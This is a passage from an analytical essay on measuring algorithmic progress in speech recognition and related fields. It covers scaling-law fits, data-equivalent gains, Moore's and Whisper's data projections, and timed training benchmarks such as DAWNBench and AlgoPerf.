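The Deep Speech 2 experiments compare methods at only a few sizes. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) makes a more systematic comparison for speech. Droppo and Elibol worked at Amazon and used 23,000 hours of untranscribed voice commands that people had spoken at home. Given part of a recording, their networks predicted the next few hundredths of a second of sound, and the loss was the difference between the predicted and actual sound.

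Droppo and Elibol trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes for up to 300,000 steps, which was less than one epoch. For each design, they fitted a power law with a floor to the lowest loss any network reached at each amount of compute.

The scaling exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, and the loss floor was 0.306 for both. Doubling the compute therefore removes about 11% of the LSTM's loss above the floor and 13% of the Transformer's. Halving that part of the loss takes 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a Transformer.

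The LSTM was better at small sizes, so the Transformer brings a gain only above the compute at which the two curves cross. With these exponents, its compute-equivalent gain grows as compute to the power 0.15. The gain would be about 2.9-fold at a thousand times the crossing point and 8-fold at a million times, which is modest for such large increases in scale. Droppo and Elibol say the Transformer's advantage will eventually appear if the trends continue, so part of it is an extrapolation.

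The floor has a strong effect on the exponents. In a related fit to 21 fully trained Transformers, Droppo and Elibol estimated it at 0.316 instead of 0.306, though they suspect the two values should be identical. Those networks had 2 to 11 layers, or about 0.4 to 66 million parameters by their formula, and trained on 134 to 23,000 hours of speech. If a network's loss falls from 0.346 to 0.326, the loss above the floor falls by half with a floor of 0.306 and by two-thirds with a floor of 0.316. The gap between the two exponents is small enough that this kind of error could matter, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

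Some of the points on the curves also come from the middle of training runs, before the learning rate came down, which can distort a comparison. The largest limitation is that the networks predicted sound rather than transcribing speech. Droppo and Elibol left the connection between their loss and accuracy on a practical task to future work. Their result is reasonable evidence that the Transformer's advantage in speech depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for language models, but it can't be converted into a gain at a given word error rate.

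### Training costs at matched accuracy in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers report the resources used for training more clearly. In *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models*, Żelasko, Dhawan and colleagues (2025) retrained NVIDIA's Canary-1B, which transcribes and translates four languages, and kept the network design and data almost the same.

| Training set-up | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | WER |
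|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 128 | 36 | 4,608 | 6.54% |
| Improved | 32 | 36 | 1,152 | 6.51% |
| Improved | 128 | 19 | 2,432 | 6.47% |

The improved set-up matched the original accuracy with a quarter of the GPU time. Using all 128 GPUs instead of 32 roughly halved the waiting time but took twice as many GPU-hours. The GPU-hours exclude the training of an earlier speech model that supplied the starting values for part of the network.

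The gain came mainly from better batches. All the recordings in a batch must have the same length, so the training program pads the shorter ones, which uses compute but doesn't help the network learn. Hannun and colleagues had already grouped recordings by length in 2014 for this reason. Żelasko and colleagues also grouped them by transcript length, and chose batch sizes that made fuller use of the GPUs' memory. When they tried the simpler method of padding every recording to 40 seconds, more than half of the audio in an average batch was padding.

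Reducing padding is a borderline case between engineering and algorithmic progress. It cuts the number of operations, so an exact FLOP count would fall, even though the network learns from the same examples in much the same way. An estimate based only on the number of parameters and the amount of real data wouldn't change.

IBM's latest small speech model provides a clearer example of each kind of improvement. In *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model*, Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues (2026) trained the same network with three optimizers on about 60,000 hours of speech, with all other settings the same. The average word error rate on seven test sets was 5.99% with AdamW and 5.93% with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts whole tables of parameters together. A variant of Muon with a different method for its main calculation reached 5.83% and beat AdamW on all seven sets. This algorithmic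 improvement reduced the error rate by about 3% relative to AdamW for the same number of training steps, but they don't report how much longer a step takes with Muon.

The developers also rewrote two parts of the code without changing what the network computes. This made transcription 49% faster and left the error rate at 5.83%. The effect on training speed was smaller. The model still trains with CTC, the loss function that Deep Speech 2 used eleven years earlier.

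A change of network design can both save training time and reduce errors. *SPEAR* (2025) compares a standard Transformer with the Zipformer, which shortens the sequence inside the network and so has fewer positions to process. Both first trained on 960 hours of audiobooks for the same number of steps, which took about 600 GPU-hours for the Transformer and 350 for the Zipformer. After further training on transcription, the Zipformer had error rates of 3.1% and 7.0% on two audiobook tests, compared with 4.1% and 9.0% for the Transformer. The Zipformer could have matched the Transformer's accuracy with less training, so its speedup at equal accuracy is probably larger than the 1.7-fold saving in GPU time. But the two networks also received the audio in different forms, so the design may not account for all of the improvement.

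The largest recent figure, a 233-fold saving in training cost, is the least informative about algorithms. *Polyglot-Lion* (2026) describes a recognizer for the languages of Singapore that cost an estimated $81 to train and has an error rate of 14.9%, while a rival with an error rate of 14.3% cost $18,862. But the cheaper system started from Qwen3-ASR, an existing speech model, and the $81 doesn't include the cost of training that model. Someone who can download Qwen3-ASR for free does save that money, but the saving is weak evidence about the efficiency of the training method.

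### No long-run series for speech

Speech recognition seems to have no long-run series like the one Hernandez and Brown built for ImageNet. Long-run estimates exist for vision and for language models, including those in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), but apparently nobody has retrained the main speech systems from 2014 onward on the same recordings and measured the compute each one needs to reach a fixed word error rate. Scaling studies such as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) estimate how much compute a speech model needs for a given performance, but not how that amount has changed over the years.

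The published results can't easily be combined into a series either. On clean recordings of audiobooks, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate of 5.3% in 2015, and IBM's model had 1.3% in 2026. Calculating a gain would require knowing how early in its training the IBM model passed 5.3%, but Kingsbury and colleagues report only final results. The training data would also be a problem, because IBM used about five times as many hours of speech as Baidu, and more than two-thirds of Baidu's recordings were its own and were never released.

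## Projecting what more training data would do

To calculate a data-equivalent gain, researchers have to estimate how much data the old method would need to match the new one. This usually requires extending a data curve past the largest training set anyone had.

### Moore's extrapolation to zero error

Moore (2003) made an early projection of this kind in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, nine years before his failed forecast of a plateau. He wanted to know how much recorded speech a recognizer would have to be trained on to transcribe as well as a person. Few researchers had published error rates for different amounts of training data, so he relied on two studies of broadcast news by Lamel, Gauvain and Adda (2000, 2002).

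Both studies tested whether a recognizer could learn from transcripts that another recognizer had produced. In the first, training on 8 hours of speech transcribed this way gave a word error rate of 26.4%, and 140 hours gave 21.0%. Filtering the transcripts using closed captions improved the results slightly. When the second study used human transcripts, the error rate fell from 33.3% with one hour of training speech to 18.0% with 123 hours.

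Moore plotted these error rates against the logarithm of the hours, saw roughly straight lines and extended them. The lines from the first study reached zero error at 3 million and 10 million hours, and those from the second at 600,000 and 800,000. By his estimate, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000, so the recognizers would need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. With 10,000 hours, they would still get 10–20% of the words wrong. He concluded that collecting more data wasn't a satisfactory way to reach human performance and that the field needed methods whose error rates fell faster as data increased.

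A straight line on this kind of plot means that every tenfold increase in data lowers the error rate by the same number of percentage points. That can't continue forever, because the error rate can't fall below zero. Under a power law, each tenfold increase removes the same proportion of the errors, so the error rate never reaches zero. Over the range of the first study, the two formulas are nearly impossible to tell apart. For the unfiltered transcripts, both a line and a power law with b = 0.08 pass within half a percentage point of every result. But at 10 million hours, the line gives an error rate of zero and the power law gives about 9%.

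The second study's results don't fit a straight line well either. With human transcripts, going from about ten minutes of speech to one hour cut the error rate by 20 percentage points, while going from 33 hours to 123 cut it by less than 3. A line through all five points would reach zero at about 3,000 hours, whereas Moore's figure of 800,000 hours matches a line through the last three.

### How to measure a data curve

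The usual procedure now is to shuffle the full training set and cut it into a series of subsets, each about twice as large as the one before. The subsets are often nested, so that each contains all the smaller ones and chance differences between samples disturb the curve less. Researchers then train a separate network on each subset, test them all on the same held-out examples and fit

error = a × (data)^(−b) + c

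Here b is the scaling exponent and c is the floor. The constant a is the error above the floor after one unit of data, so its value depends on whether the unit is an hour or a million sentences. If a new algorithm has the same b and c as the old one but a lower a, its data-equivalent gain is

data-equivalent gain = (a_old / a_new)^(1/b)

and this gain is the same at every size of training set.

Each subset also needs a network of a suitable size. A network that is too small stops improving as data is added, and its limit can then be mistaken for the limit of the task when a curve is fitted to the results. Tuning the size for every subset takes a lot of compute. In the translation study discussed below, Bansal and colleagues mostly kept the size fixed and included a separate constant for it in their formula.

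### Deep Speech 2 and the difficulty of finding the floor

In Deep Speech 2, errors fell by 40% for each tenfold increase in training audio. Amodei and colleagues measured this by training a network with 68 million parameters on random samples of their 12,000 hours of English. They reported that errors followed a power law, with about the same slope for clean and noisy recordings.

The 40% figure describes the high-data end of the curve. The error on the regular test recordings fell by 53% from 120 to 1,200 hours of training data, but by only 39% from 1,200 to 12,000 hours. This flattening suggests that the error has a floor. The table compares the measured values with two curves. One has no floor, falls by 40% for each tenfold increase in data and passes through the last measurement. The other has b = 0.46 and a floor of 5.6%.

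| Hours of speech | Measured WER | No floor, b = 0.22 | Floor of 5.6%, b = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 23.5% | 29.2% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 120,000 | – | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 1,200,000 | – | 3.0% | 5.9% |

The curve with a floor fits much better, but the value of the floor is uncertain. With a and b adjusted, any floor between about 5% and 6% fits all five measurements to within roughly 0.2 percentage points, and Amodei and colleagues don't report repeated runs that would show whether differences of that size are noise. The 5.6% floor is also not the limit for speech recognition. With the full training set, enlarging the network from 70 to 100 million parameters lowered the error from 8.4% to 7.7%, so part of the apparent floor came from the size of the network. Another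 part presumably came from mistakes in the reference transcripts, which accounted for much of the measured error on Switchboard.

The estimate of the floor, c, depends mostly on the largest training sets, where the curve has nearly levelled off. The estimate of the exponent, b, depends on how far the results for smaller sets lie above c. If few points lie on the steep part of the curve, one point can determine the fit. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which studies networks that simulate the sprays of particles from collisions, reports a floor of 7.195 and an exponent of 0.74, but also reports that the smallest dataset dominates the fit.

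### What a better algorithm is worth in data

With no floor, a fall of 40% per tenfold means that 10^(−b) = 0.6, so b = 0.22. If an algorithm multiplies the error rate by r at equal data, the old method would need

(1/r)^(1/b)

times as much data to match it. An algorithm that removes 20% of the errors is then worth (1/0.8)^(4.5), or about 2.7 times the data. One that halves the errors is worth about 23 times the data. For Amodei and colleagues, that would have meant going from 12,000 hours to about 270,000.

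These figures are sensitive to the choice of learning curve. The table shows the same calculation with other readings of the evidence, including an exponent from a separate study of the same recordings, discussed in the next part.

| Assumed curve | Data equivalent to 20% fewer errors | Data equivalent to half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.30, no floor (size of network tuned) | 2.1 times | 10 times |
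| b = 0.22, no floor (40% per tenfold) | 2.7 times | 23 times |
| b = 0.17, no floor (slope of the last doubling) | 3.8 times | 61 times |
| b = 0.46, floor of 5.6%, starting from 8.5% | 7 times | Unreachable |

For a 20% improvement, the estimates in the first three rows agree within a factor of two. For halving the error, they range from 10 to 61, and the curve that fits best gives no estimate because half of 8.5% is below the lowest error it predicts. Data-equivalent gains are therefore fairly trustworthy for small improvements but become guesswork for large ones.

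Amodei and colleagues suspected that there was "little room" for a general speech system to improve on clean read speech. Their system, Deep Speech 2, had an error rate of 5.3% on clean audiobooks. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that the record had fallen to 1.4% seven years later. If each tenfold increase in data cut the error rate by 40%, Deep Speech 2 would have needed about 400 times as much data to reach 1.4%, or some 5 million hours. That figure is not a measured gain in algorithms, because the projection extends the curve far beyond its last point and developers were by then also using up to a million hours of untranscribed speech.

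### Four domains and one slope for each

If better methods changed b as well as a, there would be no single conversion factor, even for small improvements. The first broad test was *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017), which measured data curves in four domains, including translation and speech, using about 50 years of GPU time in total.

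For each domain, the researchers took a leading network design and a large training set, then trained on subsets that started at around 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled at each step. They removed techniques that limit overfitting, such as weight decay, to find the smallest network that could overfit each subset. They then searched for the best network size at each step, and often retuned the batch size and learning rate as well. The resulting curve shows how the best network performs at each amount of data, so it doesn't flatten just because a network is too small.

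| Task | Measure | b | Fall per tenfold data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Language modelling, words | Loss | 0.066–0.070 | 14–15% | 20,000–36,000 times |
| Language modelling, characters | Loss | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Image classification | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.296–0.299 | 50% | 10 times |

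Hestness and colleagues give an overall range of −0.07 to −0.35 for their exponents, with −0.35 for the loss in image classification. The exponent depends on the measure as well as the task. For the same image classifiers, it was −0.31 for top-1 error and −0.49 for top-5 error, and the top-5 figure is outside their stated range.

The finding that better models shift the curve without changing its slope rests on comparisons in language modelling and speech. For predicting words, LSTMs of two and four layers had almost the same exponent as recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure. In speech, a version of Deep Speech 2 and a network with attention had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. For predicting characters, changing the optimizer from plain gradient descent to Adam lowered the whole curve by about 5%. Because the curve is so flat, getting the same improvement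 from data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data.

The translation results show why exponents from different studies should be compared with caution. Hestness and colleagues fitted the same task and training data in two ways. When they kept the network's size fixed and included a floor, they got exponents of 0.36 for a network with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for one with 48 million. When they tuned the size and left out the floor, the exponent was 0.128. With no floor, a 10% improvement would be worth 1.3 times as much data at an exponent of 0.36 and 2.3 times as much at 0.128, so applying b from one kind of fit to another will give the wrong gain.

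Training on more data also requires larger networks. For the two-layer LSTMs that predicted words, the best number of parameters grew as data to the power 0.69, so ten times the data required nearly five times the parameters. If the compute per word grows in proportion to the parameters, one pass through the larger dataset takes about 50 times as much compute. An algorithm that saves a developer from collecting ten times the data would therefore reduce compute by more than a factor of ten.

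The finding may not generalize. Hestness and colleagues tested no Transformers, and they tested only one design for translation. They also fitted the middle part of each curve. Their largest networks tended to do worse than the trend, which they attributed to harder optimization and limited GPU memory. Later experiments on language models found design changes that alter the slope.

They couldn't explain the exponents' values because the theory they knew of mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) has since connected the exponent for data-limited language models to two statistical properties of the language itself. If that is right, it would help explain why different networks trained on the same text have similar slopes.

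### Architecture and noise in translation data

Google's translation researchers repeated the test with Transformers and far more data. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German systems on up to 512 million sentence pairs and produced 20 data curves, each with ten sizes of training set. They used a different formula:

loss = α × (1/D + C)^p

D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, p is the scaling exponent and C reflects the limited capacity of the network. With little data, 1/D is much larger than C and the loss falls as D^(−p). With a lot of data, C dominates and the loss levels off at α × C^p. The transition happens around D = 1/C.

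They compared three designs with about 300 million parameters each: a standard encoder-decoder Transformer, a decoder-only Transformer, and a hybrid with a Transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. The same exponent, 0.285, fitted all three well. They conclude that a developer can make up for a slightly worse architecture by multiplying the training data by a constant factor, (α₁/α₂)^(1/p). For the hybrid compared with the standard Transformer, that factor is only 1.08.

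However, the factor is constant only while data is the bottleneck. According to the fitted values, the hybrid needs about 11% more data to match a standard Transformer trained on 1 million pairs, and nearly 50% more to match one trained on 10 million. If the Transformer is trained on more than roughly 37 million pairs, the hybrid can't match it with any amount of data, because the hybrid's loss levels off at 0.97 and the Transformer's at 0.87. The decoder-only network starts ahead of the standard Transformer and falls behind at around 9 million pairs. So two curves with the same p can still cross if C differs. Larger networks would reach these limits at larger datasets, but a developer choosing between networks of a given size has to take C into account.

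The common exponent is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Bansal and colleagues fitted one p to all the designs at once, and it described the results well. Such a fit could look good even if the slopes differed slightly. They also say that the result may not hold for very different architectures.

The researchers studied data quality in the same way. They started with about 750 million sentence pairs collected from the web and applied two filters to remove bad translations. The stricter filter kept about 300 million pairs.

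The fitted values imply that, while data is scarce, a network needs about 1.8 times as much unfiltered data to perform as well as one trained on the stricter filter's output. But that filter needs 2.5 raw pairs for each pair it keeps, so a developer who is short of data would do better to keep everything. Filtering is better for a developer who is short of compute.

Artificial noise did more lasting damage. Bansal and colleagues scrambled characters, deleted words and mismatched some of the sentence pairs, first in the English source sentences and then in the German translations. Again one exponent fitted all the curves, but with noisy translations the loss levels off at about 2.0, compared with 0.87 for clean data. The fitted curves imply that a network trained on unlimited pairs with noisy translations would do no better than one trained on about a million clean pairs.

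Back-translation was the only change that clearly altered the slope. In this method, a machine translates real German sentences into English to create extra training pairs. The exponent was about 0.19 for such data and 0.28 for human translations, so the benefit of adding machine-made pairs falls further behind that of adding human ones as the dataset grows. Using a larger network to make the pairs lowered the curve but didn't restore the slope.

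### Whisper as a check on the projections

OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper is a rough check on Moore's projection. Radford and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, which is within his range of 600,000 to 10 million hours, although only about 438,000 of Whisper's hours were English speech with English transcripts. The error did not approach zero. A large version of Whisper got 2.7% of the words wrong on clean audiobooks, 4.0% on TED talks, 13.8% on Switchboard and 36.4% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone.

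Moore's figures were for recognizers of the early 2000s that were trained and tested on broadcast news. Whisper is a Transformer trained on many kinds of audio, with transcripts of uneven quality, and none of its training examples came from the collections used to test it. Because of these differences, Whisper's results can't show how Moore's recognizers would have performed with as much data, but they do show that a much better method still makes errors with data on the scale he projected.

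Zero errors was also the wrong target for matching people, who make mistakes too. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper against professional transcribers on 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, and found the professionals only a fraction of a percentage point better. Moore's broader conclusion, that machines would need two to three orders of magnitude more speech than a person, has proved more accurate. The version of Whisper that beat human listeners in English listening tests had trained on over 500 years of speech, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. Five hundred years is about 4.4 million hours, or some 440 times Moore's estimate of what a ten-year-old had heard.

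Radford and colleagues also measured a data curve, by training a medium-sized Whisper on samples of the full dataset:

| Hours in training set | English WER | Multilingual WER | Translation into English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% | 0.2 |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% | 1.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% | 7.9 |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% | 13.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% | 24.8 |

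A forecaster with only the first five rows would have badly underestimated the error in the sixth. The multilingual error follows a power law up to 54,486 hours, and extending it gives about 16% for the full dataset, but the actual error was 29.2%. At Deep Speech 2's rate of a 40% reduction in error for each tenfold increase in data, the English error would have fallen from 10.9% to 6.2%, but it only fell to 9.9%.

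Radford and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from so much data, or that speech recognition may be near the limit of what more data can improve. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it kept the network's size fixed. For English, they also suggest that the system was approaching human accuracy.

### Where projections fail

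At the low end, a network may have too little data to learn anything useful. Hestness and colleagues found that image classifiers with fewer than about 25 images per category did little better than guessing, and Whisper's translations were practically worthless with 7,000 hours of audio or less. Including such points in the fit distorts the slope. *Decoding the decoder* (2026), which covers systems that turn brain recordings into text, leaves out the smallest subset when projecting from 8,800 training trials to 100,000. That projection also assumes that the added data would be like the existing data, which is doubtful when electrodes drift over time.

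Wrong labels can make the amount of data misleading. Whisper's training set seemed to contain 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish, yet the system scored only 13 BLEU on Welsh. Most of the supposedly Welsh audio was English that an automatic language detector had misclassified.

A data curve also applies only to the kind of speech in its test set. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a recognizer trained on audiobooks. Both got 2.7% of the words wrong on clean audiobooks, but across 13 other test sets Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%. A curve measured on audiobooks would have missed most of the benefit of Whisper's larger and more varied training set. But on the phone calls in Switchboard, IBM's 2021 system, trained on about 2,000 hours of similar calls, got 4.3% of the words wrong. That was less than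 a third of Whisper's error rate, although the scoring rules differed.

Finally, the data can run out. Halving Whisper's errors at Deep Speech 2's rate would take about 15 million hours of transcribed speech, and Whisper would need even more because its own curve is flatter. Repeating the same examples can only partly replace new data. In the particle-physics study, the network with the smallest dataset reached its best loss after 6 of 196 scheduled passes, and further passes didn't help.

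A close fit doesn't rule out any of these problems. *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (2025) fits WER as a power law in both network size and hours of audio, with no floor. It treats the close match with its measured results as strong validation, but the curve appears to have been fitted to those same results. Bansal and colleagues ran a harder test. They left one network shape out of the fit and accurately predicted its losses, but this doesn't test a projection to larger datasets either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating a power law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between regimes.

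### Hours and variety in multilingual speech

Recent work on multilingual speech suggests that hours alone are a poor measure of training data. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained 13 models for speech recognition and translation, with 250 million to 18 billion parameters, on up to 360,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. Model size explained about 95% of the variation in error within a language, which supports the abstract's claim that scaling laws reliably predict final performance. However, the amount of training data for a language explained only about half of the variation between languages.

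Radford and colleagues had found a closer relationship for Whisper, where data explained 83% of the variation and the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in data. That corresponds to b = 0.25, close to the figure for Deep Speech 2. But languages also differ in their spelling, their similarity to other languages in the training set and the quality of their recordings, so a comparison between them isn't a data curve.

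The OWLS experiment that varies the data trained a model with 1 billion parameters on six datasets, from 11,250 to 360,000 hours. For several languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, the error hardly improved between about 22,000 and 180,000 hours. It then fell sharply when Chen and colleagues added 180,000 hours of YouTube recordings, which came from a different source than the earlier data. New kinds of recordings could therefore still reduce the error after more of the same kind had largely stopped helping. In 2015, Amodei and colleagues had already guessed that the variety of speakers, microphones and background noise mattered as much as the number of hours.

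The extra data helped the largest model much less on four standard tests. Doubling the training set to 360,000 hours left the 18-billion-parameter model's error rate at 4.8% on a Mandarin test and 2.0% on clean English audiobooks. The error rate fell from 7.5% to 7.2% in Japanese and from 15.2% to 15.0% in Korean. If a tenfold increase in data removes 40% of errors, a doubling should remove about 14%, but the largest reduction here was 4%. Chen and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, so better tuning might have produced larger reductions.

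The mix of recordings is hard to study in Whisper because OpenAI never released the training data. *OLMoASR* (2025) describes an open collection of similar scale, built to test how the choice of data affects a recognizer when the architecture is fixed. It argues that earlier attempts to reproduce Whisper from academic datasets fell short largely because of what was in the data, despite improvements to the network and training recipe. If so, a data-equivalent gain should be stated in terms of the kind of data as well as the amount. An algorithm worth 2.7 times as many hours of similar recordings might be worth far fewer hours of recordings that add new speakers and settings.

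## Timed competitions to reach a fixed target

Organizers of a timed competition set a task and a target level of performance, then rank entrants by the time or money they take to train a network to that level. The ratio between two entrants' times or costs is measured directly, without the extrapolation that makes large data-equivalent gains so unreliable. But time and money also depend on chips, prices and software, so how much of a gain reflects algorithmic progress depends on the competition's rules.

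### DAWNBench and the 184-fold fall in cost

In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) describe a contest that their Stanford research group, DAWN, opened in November 2017. The main task was to train an image classifier on ImageNet to 93% top-5 accuracy, roughly the level of ResNet-50. The contest ranked entries separately by training time and by the cost of renting the machines.

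Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, by September 2017. That date can't be right, because the contest hadn't started by then. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* leaderboard lists the $12.60 entry, which ran on Google's chips, under September 2018. This fits Hernandez and Brown's remark that the entry came less than a year after the announcement. In March 2020 a team from Alibaba lowered the cost to $7.43, bringing the total reduction to a factor of 313. The contest closed that month in favour of a successor, MLPerf.

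A 184-fold fall in ten months means the cost halved about every six weeks. Hernandez and Brown list four things that a cost in dollars combines: better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips. The fall therefore doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone. The $12.60 and $7.43 entries both trained a ResNet-50, a design from 2015, so newer network designs weren't the reason. EfficientNet's saving in FLOP over ResNet-50 came in 2019, too late to contribute to the fall.

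### Schedules, image sizes and prices

In *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, Howard (2018) gives a good account of what his team at fast.ai, a small teaching and research lab, changed for its entries. Two of the changes were clearly algorithmic.

The first was a learning-rate schedule called super-convergence. It slowly raises the learning rate to a very high value while lowering momentum, the share of earlier steps carried into the next one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the leading entry had taken a little over an hour to reach 94% accuracy. Howard's group trained a ResNet-50 to that accuracy in about 15 minutes. The schedule failed on ImageNet, where networks trained at such high rates couldn't reach 93%.

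For ImageNet, the group increased the image size during training instead. Training started on images of 128 by 128 pixels, rather than the usual 224 by 224, and finished on 288 by 288. The number of operations in a convolutional network is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so an early epoch took about a third of the normal compute and a late one about 1.7 times the normal amount. Howard thought the variety of sizes also reduced overfitting.

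Other savings had little to do with the algorithm. The group used 16-bit arithmetic, which newer chips had special units for, and rented spare cloud capacity at about a third of the list price. DAWNBench calculated every entry's cost at list price, so the $25 in Howard's title would be about $75 under the contest's rules. According to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, some improvements came only from upgrading the software.

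Nobody seems to have divided the 184-fold fall among these causes, and a clean division may not be possible. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* found that the best CIFAR-10 entry needed its software, hardware and training changes together. For example, 16-bit arithmetic helps much more on a chip built for it. The paper also found that some ImageNet entries on GPUs ran at as little as a tenth of the chips' top speed, so costs could still fall a lot without a better algorithm.

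Ranking by time favors different runs than ranking by cost. Alibaba's $7.43 run used one machine. Its run on 16 machines had the fastest time on the leaderboard, 2 minutes 38 seconds, but the 16-machine entry in the cost ranking came to $14.42. Coleman and colleagues found that runs spread over many machines could spend more than half their time on communication.

### How the threshold affects the ranking

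The organizers also tested how much the results depended on the 93% target. They compared two actual entries with ResNets whose learning-rate schedules had been shortened to reach 91% or 92% as fast as possible. The shortened schedules worked for the lower targets, but networks trained with them could fail to reach higher ones, so a recipe can win at 91% and never reach 93%. The organizers concluded that the threshold has to be high if the aim is a good model, because a low one encourages tricks that sacrifice accuracy for speed.

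When the target is high, an entry may reach it in only some runs. Coleman and colleagues reran the top entries five times each. One of fast.ai's entries reached 93% in only three of the five runs, and another in four. Times varied by at most about 12% between runs, so a twofold difference is easy to tell from chance, but a 5% difference often isn't.

Entrants might also have tuned their networks to the particular images used for the target. To check, Coleman and colleagues collected 2,864 new photographs from Flickr. The contest's networks classified 91.3–92.6% of them correctly, compared with 92.2% for a standard ResNet-50, so any such tuning had at most a small effect.

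### AlgoPerf: only the training algorithm varies

MLPerf fixed the network and the optimizer, which makes it mainly a test of hardware and software. AlgoPerf, also run by MLCommons, tests training algorithms instead. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* describes its design, which fixes the hardware and the "workloads", each a combination of a dataset, a network, a loss function and a target. The first competition had eight workloads. Two were speech recognizers, one of them based on Deep Speech, one was a Transformer for translation, and two were image classifiers. The other three covered medical scans, advertising clicks and the properties of molecules.

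Entrants could supply only four pieces of code: the rule that updates the parameters, the optimizer's starting state, the selection of training examples and the batch size. They couldn't change the network. This restriction excludes most of the progress from AlexNet to EfficientNet, but it means a faster time must come from the training algorithm or from how efficiently the entrant coded it.

The rules on tuning are the most unusual part. An optimizer has settings, such as the learning rate, that somebody has to choose, and a new optimizer can look good simply because its inventors spent longer choosing them. AlgoPerf has two sets of rules to deal with this:

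- Under external tuning, the entrant supplies one range of settings for all workloads. The organizers draw five combinations from it, run them all and count the fastest. They repeat this five times and take the median.
- Under self-tuning, the entrant gets one run per repetition and no outside help. Any time the program spends trying out settings counts towards its score. In the first competition these entries had three times as long to finish.

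A run that misses the target within its time limit scores nothing. The organizers combine the remaining times by asking, for each factor τ between 1 and 4, on what share ρ(τ) of the workloads an entry finished within τ times the fastest entry's time. The score is the average of that share:

score = (1/3) × ∫ ρ(τ) dτ, from τ = 1 to τ = 4

The formula rewards reliability across workloads much more than being the fastest on some of them. An entry that is the fastest on half the workloads and fails on the others scores 0.5, while one that takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest entry on every workload scores 0.83.

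### Results of the first competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on 18 entries from ten teams, which took about 49,000 hours to score on eight-GPU machines. Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning category. It adjusts groups of parameters together, whereas the popular Adam family scales each parameter's step separately. On average, it cut training time by about 28% (a 1.4-fold speedup) compared with a well-tuned Adam-family baseline, but it was the fastest on only two of the eight workloads.

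Its gains in speech and translation were smaller than the average. The table gives times as a share of the time limit.

| Workload | Baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Fastest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Speech, Deep Speech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Translation, Transformer | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Images, vision Transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Schedule-Free AdamW was the fastest entry on translation. It replaces the usual decline in learning rate with an average over the parameter values from the whole run. A version of it also won under self-tuning, where it was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8%. On the seven workloads that both could train, this version was about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline, although that baseline had five parallel attempts at each workload.

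These gains are modest next to a 184-fold fall in cost, but they are much better evidence about algorithms. They still partly reflect engineering. Entrants could use either of two software libraries, and an early LSTM in one took twice as long on the Deep Speech workload as the LSTM in the other. The organizers had to fix this to make the comparison meaningful. The 28% also depends on counting every failed run as reaching the target just as time ran out, and no entry reached the target on all eight workloads.

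### Unequal tuning and runs of different lengths

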